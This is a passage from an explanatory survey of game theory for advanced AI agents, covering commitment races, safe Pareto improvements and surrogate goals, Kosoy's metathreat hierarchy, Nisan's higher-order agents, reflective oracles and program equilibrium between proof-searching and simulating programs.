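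### Softening the clash

In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that agents don't have to hurry ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). According to the post, an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it looks at the other side's commitment. Each side can deliberately avoid looking while it works out a moderate demand. The demands might overlap slightly, but the commitments can include rules that keep the damage in proportion.

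In the post's example, two agents divide a pie and each commits to taking 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half a percentage point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each agent's penalty reduces the other's share, which increases the other's penalty in turn, until both shares settle at x = 49 − ½(51 − x), or 47% each. The second penalty discourages gambling. Without it, an agent could demand 70% in the hope of meeting one that asks for only 30%, and would still keep 49% if the gamble failed.

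The proposal depends on both sides making good guesses. If each demanded 60%, the same rules would leave them with 20% each and destroy the other 60% of the pie. Its author also retreated from the main claim within days. On 13 April the author gave the solution a 75% chance of working, worrying that an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately while still deciding. By 16 April the author had found a potentially fatal flaw, involving agents that have turned themselves into "rocks with ultimatums", which can't negotiate or accept less than they demand. A sensible agent could add an exception to its commitment and give way to any rock that became one without knowing about the exception. This would avoid some fights without encouraging anyone who knew about the exception to become a rock. But if all sensible agents add it, turning into a rock without thinking becomes a winning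 move, which restarts the commitment race.

A commenter gave a different reason for hope. Refusing a rock's offer punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, which may deter agents from making it. If unfair agents often hid behind rocks, others would learn to suspect every rock and refuse it. Appel thought this might be a better account than the original, but was less certain that the races end fairly. Appel still defended the narrower claim that a small overlap need not grow into a disaster.

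In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, discusses the case of large overlaps. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has. Promising to back down if the demands clash may not solve this, because the other AI could exploit the promise by demanding more.

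The group's preferred remedy is to make the clash less destructive without changing the demands. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. For example, the two AIs could agree to simulate a war if bargaining fails, and to honour the result instead of fighting. Suppose a real war would destroy half of the resource, and each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each would get an average of 25% of the original resource by fighting and 50% by simulating. Neither has to lower its demand or agree with the other about what is fair, so the arrangement could also help Kokotajlo's two punishers of bullying.

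Another kind of safe Pareto improvement uses a *surrogate goal*. An agent builds a successor that cares about some new thing slightly more than about what the agent values. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor then has a reason to threaten the new thing, and if they carry out the threat, the agent loses nothing it originally cared about. The successor has to give in about as readily as before, or the threatener would have no reason to change targets.

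Each agent must also find these arrangements worth joining. If clashes become less harmful, an agent may be tempted to demand more, and others may then refuse to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering a requirement that an agent demand the same amount whether or not its counterpart takes part. An agent could meet this requirement by demanding 60% in both cases, even if it would have demanded only 50% had it known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. It's still unclear whether the counterpart should object to this.

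In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which agents would each choose the same safe Pareto improvement, one that leaves nobody worse off than if they had fully conceded. If both sides demanded 60%, each would get at least 40%. But the result assumes that agents commit independently and can verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments. It also assumes that agents don't expect non-participants to bargain harder against participants. Without such conditions, agents might insist on different improvements and then have to bargain over which to use.

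The Center on Long-Term Risk expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that AIs or their developers could rule them out by accident. Surrogate goals, for instance, may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An AI that rushes to commit to its 60% could lose the chance to use a surrogate goal.

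## Repairs that let equals play each other

In Appel's hierarchy, two players at the same level can't play each other because each strategy needs an input from one level below its own. Vanessa Kosoy's *Superrationality in arbitrary games* (2015) describes an earlier hierarchy without this problem, which she named the *metathreat hierarchy*. There, a strategy at level k + 1 takes the other players' level-k strategies and the results of m coin flips, and returns one of the player's own level-k strategies. A level-1 strategy is therefore a reaction function with some randomness. Because inputs and outputs are both one level down, two players at the same level can always play each other.

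### Letting the reactions run

When both players are at level 1, the process starts from any pair of actions, and each player repeatedly reacts to the other's last action. The resulting random sequence of pairs is a Markov chain, and each player's payoff is an average over the pairs, weighted by their long-run frequencies.

Those frequencies must not depend on where the process starts. Two strict copiers fail this test, since they cooperate forever if both start by cooperating and defect forever if both start by defecting. Kosoy excludes such strategies by requiring every strategy to have some output that stays possible whatever the others do. With two coin flips, that output has at least a one-in-four chance at every step. From any position, two players therefore have at least a one-in-sixteen chance of both producing these outputs at the next step. Every run keeps returning to that pair,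 so the long-run frequencies are the same wherever it starts.

"Always defect" meets the condition. Best response in Chicken doesn't, because no action is a best response to both swerving and going straight.

Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma has two coin flips, and both always answer cooperation with cooperation and answer defection with cooperation one time in four. From any starting pair of moves, they eventually both cooperate and then never stop, so each earns 3. If one player switches to another rule and ends up cooperating with probability p, the forgiving player cooperates with probability p + ¼(1 − p). The switcher's average payoff is then 2 + 1.75p − 0.75p², which increases throughout the range from p = 0 to p = 1.

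| Rule played against the forgiving player | Switcher cooperates | Forgiving player cooperates | Switcher's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0% | 25% | 2.0 |
| Cooperate ¾ of the time after cooperation, never after defection | 43% | 57% | 2.61 |
| Cooperate ¾ of the time after cooperation, ¼ after defection | 60% | 70% | 2.78 |
| The forgiving rule itself | 100% | 100% | 3 |

So neither player gains by switching. A single coin wouldn't be enough, because the least forgiving version of the rule would then cooperate after half of all defections, and an opponent who ignored it and tossed a fair coin would average 3.125.

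### Why Kosoy needs a temperature

Two unconditional defectors are also in equilibrium at level 1, since nothing does better than defection against someone who always defects. Kosoy removes this equilibrium by letting the players make mistakes. At temperature T, a player picks each strategy with probability proportional to e^(u/T), where u is the strategy's expected payoff. If one strategy is worth 1 more than another, the player picks it about 2.7 times as often at T = 1 and about 22,000 times as often at T = 0.1. As T falls to zero, the mistakes disappear, and those that lose the most payoff disappear fastest. Kosoy keeps only the equilibria that this process can approach in the limit.

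The table shows why unconditional defection is a poor choice while players still make mistakes. The rule in its second row never cooperates after a defection, so it does as well as "always defect" against an unconditional defector, but it earns 2.61 instead of 2 against a forgiving player. An older test, trembling-hand equilibrium, also allows for mistakes, but it requires only that the equilibrium survive *some* pattern of small mistakes. Kosoy rejected it because one can construct patterns that let bad equilibria survive.

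She believed, but did not prove, that with many coin flips only one kind of level-1 behaviour survives in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players always return cooperation, and they forgive defection with the smallest probability the coins allow, 2⁻ᵐ. Mutual cooperation would then be the only level-1 outcome. Replying to a question from Stuart Armstrong, she added that this depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. Mutual cooperation must pay each player at least the average of what a lone defector and a lone cooperator get. Hofstadter's payoffs meet this condition, because mutual cooperation pays 3 dollars and the average is 2.5. If the lone defector got 7 dollars instead of 5, the average would be 3.5, and both players would want to cooperate less often.

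The restriction to levels also helps rule out equilibria sustained by threats. Kosoy had first considered letting players submit any program that reads the other's program. For any probability p, one can write a program that cooperates with probability p against its own copies and defects against everything else. Two copies with p = ½ average 2.25 each, and neither player can switch programs without dropping to 1 or less. Kosoy read this as an endless tower of threats: defect against anyone who doesn't cooperate at rate p, defect against anyone who doesn't make that threat, and so on. Her temperature test doesn't remove these programs when p is above zero. She argued that cutting the tower off at a finite level does remove them, because nobody has a reason to make the topmost threat, and without it the threats below fail in turn.

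Kosoy called her post an informal summary. She left open whether the outcomes settle down at high levels and whether they are always *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other outcome would help one player without hurting another. She also didn't know what happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma above level 1, or whether giving the players shared coin flips would change anything at high levels.

### Does the method correlate the players?

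*Confusions re* praises this hierarchy for handling equals and larger groups, but cautions that it will in general correlate the players' actions, as though both could see the same random bits. Two players at level 1 are an exception. A's next action depends on B's last action and A's own coin flips, and B's next action depends on A's last action and B's own coin flips. If their last actions were independent, their next actions are too. Independent play at the right frequencies therefore leads to the same distribution again, and because there is only one stable distribution, the players' actions in it are independent.

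Appel's remark holds one level up. Suppose two level-2 strategies each return the forgiving rule or "always defect" with equal probability. A quarter of the time both return the forgiving rule, and both players cooperate. Each player cooperates 5/16 of the time, so if their actions were independent, both would cooperate only about one time in ten. The actions are correlated because a single draw of two level-1 rules determines both.

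With a third player, moves can be correlated even at level 1, because A and B can both react to what C just did. Kosoy's definition also has a gap in this case. It describes the stable distribution as independent mixtures, one per player, and relies on the Markov chain to make it unique. Suppose three players each show heads if both of the others just did, and otherwise show heads one time in four. The chain eventually reaches a state where everyone shows heads forever. But if all three independently show heads one third of the time, those frequencies also reproduce themselves, since 1/9 + ¼ × 8/9 = 1/3. With three or more players, the definition therefore has to use the chain's own stable distribution, in which the players' moves may be correlated.

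### Nisan's version

*My take on higher-order game theory*, which Nisan published in November 2021, keeps the idea that each order acts on the order below but replaces the running chain with consistent beliefs. An agent of order n + 1 takes a probability distribution over what its opponent might be at order n and returns a distribution over what it will be at order n itself. When two such agents meet, Nisan looks for a pair of distributions in which each is the correct response to the other, then draws an agent of order n from each and repeats until only actions remain. If several pairs are consistent, Nisan counts the worst one, which gives a lower bound on what the agent can expect. The two copiers in the Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore count on a payoff of only 1, because mutual defection is among their fixed points.

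Nisan's example of high-order play is a third-order agent that commits to cooperating 51% as often as its opponent does. With Hofstadter's payoffs, an opponent who cooperates with probability q has an average payoff of 1 + 1.04q − 0.51q², which is highest at q = 1. The opponent therefore always cooperates and gets 1.53, while the committed agent gets 3.98. With these payoffs, any rate above one half would also make the opponent always cooperate. The outcome is Pareto efficient but very lopsided, so efficiency doesn't guarantee fairness.

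The test for equals is how an agent does against itself. Nisan's first-order best responder reaches a Nash equilibrium against itself, and so does the obvious second-order one. In the post, Nisan promises a different second-order agent that would respond optimally to every first-order agent and also reach a Pareto-efficient outcome against its own copy. The post's summary table already lists "Pareto optimum" for order 2. By the end of May 2025, Nisan had published three more posts on the forum, all on other subjects, and the promised agent had not appeared there.

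Nisan also hoped to extend the construction to infinite order, where an agent would respond to beliefs about other infinite-order agents. There would be no higher level, so agents would have no incentive to move up. But parts of the mathematics are missing. The construction needs a space of probability distributions, perhaps one containing whole sets of distributions, that can express a free choice among fixed points. Higher-order agents also have to compute fixed points themselves, and Nisan wasn't sure that they can do so continuously. A commenter proposed always choosing the most random fixed point, which is unique. Two copiers would then each cooperate half the time, for an average payoff of 2.25.

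### Oracles that choose the fixed point

If there are many fixed points, something outside the players could pick one. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced an idealised device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. When asked whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, it answers correctly unless the true probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

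The randomness prevents a contradiction. A program could query the oracle for which of two outputs the program is more likely to give, and then give the other, so any definite answer would be wrong. Because the reflective oracle answers at random, the program gives each output half the time, and neither is more likely. The same thing happens in Matching Pennies. If two players each use the oracle to predict the other and make the best response, they play a Nash equilibrium.

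Many reflective oracles exist, and when a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the players reach. The players must all consult the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) speculates that this requirement may be reasonable for partly cooperative groups, such as members of a common culture. It is harder to defend for strangers, who would first have to agree on an oracle.

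A *cooperative oracle* is a reflective oracle chosen to give Pareto-efficient results. For the two copiers, it selects mutual cooperation from all the possible fixed points. The definition needs care because the oracle serves every possible program at once. If the Prisoner's Dilemma includes a jailer who wants the prisoners to get the longest possible sentences but can't affect what they do, any change that helps the prisoners hurts the jailer, so every outcome counts as Pareto efficient. The same problem arises across all possible programs because, for any set of preferences, some program has the opposite ones.

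The repair is to "stratify" efficiency according to who depends on whom. The prisoners' strategies and payoffs depend only on each other, while the jailer's payoff depends on the prisoners. An improvement must now help some player without hurting anyone that player depends on, and it must leave unrelated games alone. The jailer's preferences therefore no longer affect how the oracle settles the prisoners' game.

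Even so, a cooperative oracle can only choose among the fixed points of the players' strategies. When two best responders play the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only fixed point is mutual defection. The same is true when one player copies its opponent and the other cooperates one percentage point less often than its opponent.

Appel has a deeper objection to the basic set-up, in which an agent is a strategy with a utility function attached and the two need not be related. If both copiers' preferences were reversed, their programs would behave exactly as before, but the oracle would now pick mutual defection. In Appel's view, an agent is just its strategy, and a utility function at the lowest level of the theory is a mistake. In a comment on the post, Nisan agreed about the utility functions but still thought reflective oracles were a good idea, and wondered whether their fixed points could be combined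 with commitments that the players refine step by step. The objection doesn't apply to reflective oracles themselves, because their definition refers only to what programs output.

### Programs without levels

Program games don't need to place one player a level above another, because any program can read any other. A Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs is called a *program equilibrium*. The difficulty is instead in running the programs, since two programs that each need the other's output first may never finish.

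Comparing source code avoids the problem but, as the first section described, fails if one program has an extra space. Searching for proofs is more robust. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan's 2026 interview, Oesterheld describes a simple program that cooperates if it finds a proof that "if this program cooperates, the other one will", and otherwise defects. The proof is easy when the program plays its own copy, because both halves of the sentence then make the same claim. A program can also look for a proof that the opponent will cooperate. This works, despite seeming circular, because of Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Andrew Critch showed that the programs still cooperate when they check only proofs up to some length, provided the limits are high enough;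 the two limits needn't be equal.

DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. What happens when they meet was an open problem until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length. In their proof system the two actions are interchangeable labels, so swapping the labels turns any proof into another of the same length. CupodBot is DupocBot with the labels swapped, so the two must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, because it would first need a false proof that the defector cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues also checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. By the same symmetry,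 two CupodBots with long enough searches defect against each other, just as two DupocBots cooperate.

A third repair uses simulation. Oesterheld's program cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies the result. When two such programs play, each simulates the other, which simulates it in turn, but each layer has a chance ε of stopping, so the process ends. This is the same as Kosoy's forgiving rule, which always cooperates in response to cooperation, and does so in response to defection with probability ε. As before, an unconditional defector averages 1 + 4ε against it. At ε = 0.01 that is 1.04, but two of these programs playing each other need about 99 layers of simulation on average. A simulating program and a proof-searching one also cooperate with each other.

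With three players, a program that simulates both opponents starts two new simulations at each layer, and they multiply faster than they stop. Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer solved this by giving all the simulations the same string of random numbers, so that they all stop together. If the players share such a string, their programs can sustain the same results as players who meet repeatedly. With only private randomness, the sustainable outcomes are harder to describe. In Oesterheld's example, Alice cheats with a small probability. The other two players simulate her with different random numbers, so one may see her cheat while the other doesn't, and they fail to punish her together. Appel also noticed the value of shared random bits in the metathreat hierarchy.

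None of this selects an equilibrium. Programs that compare source code can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit them to. In Oesterheld's example, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With Hofstadter's payoffs they get 1.8 and 3.8, and the first player accepts this because the alternative is mutual defection, which gives each of them 1. Oesterheld has "very mixed feelings" about such theorems because they allow many terrible outcomes as well as good ones. Filan pointed out that having more equilibria also makes the players less likely to choose the same one. The people who write the programs choose them without seeing each other's choices, so they are also equals with a coordination problem.

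Oesterheld suggests that giving the programs less information about each other might help, because it can support fewer equilibria. In some cases where each program receives only a measure of how similar the other is to itself, he and his co-authors found that only good equilibria remain. But hiding too much destroys cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can always swap its program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player, only the pure equilibria of the original game survive. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, because when both programs always defect, neither player gains by switching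 to another program.
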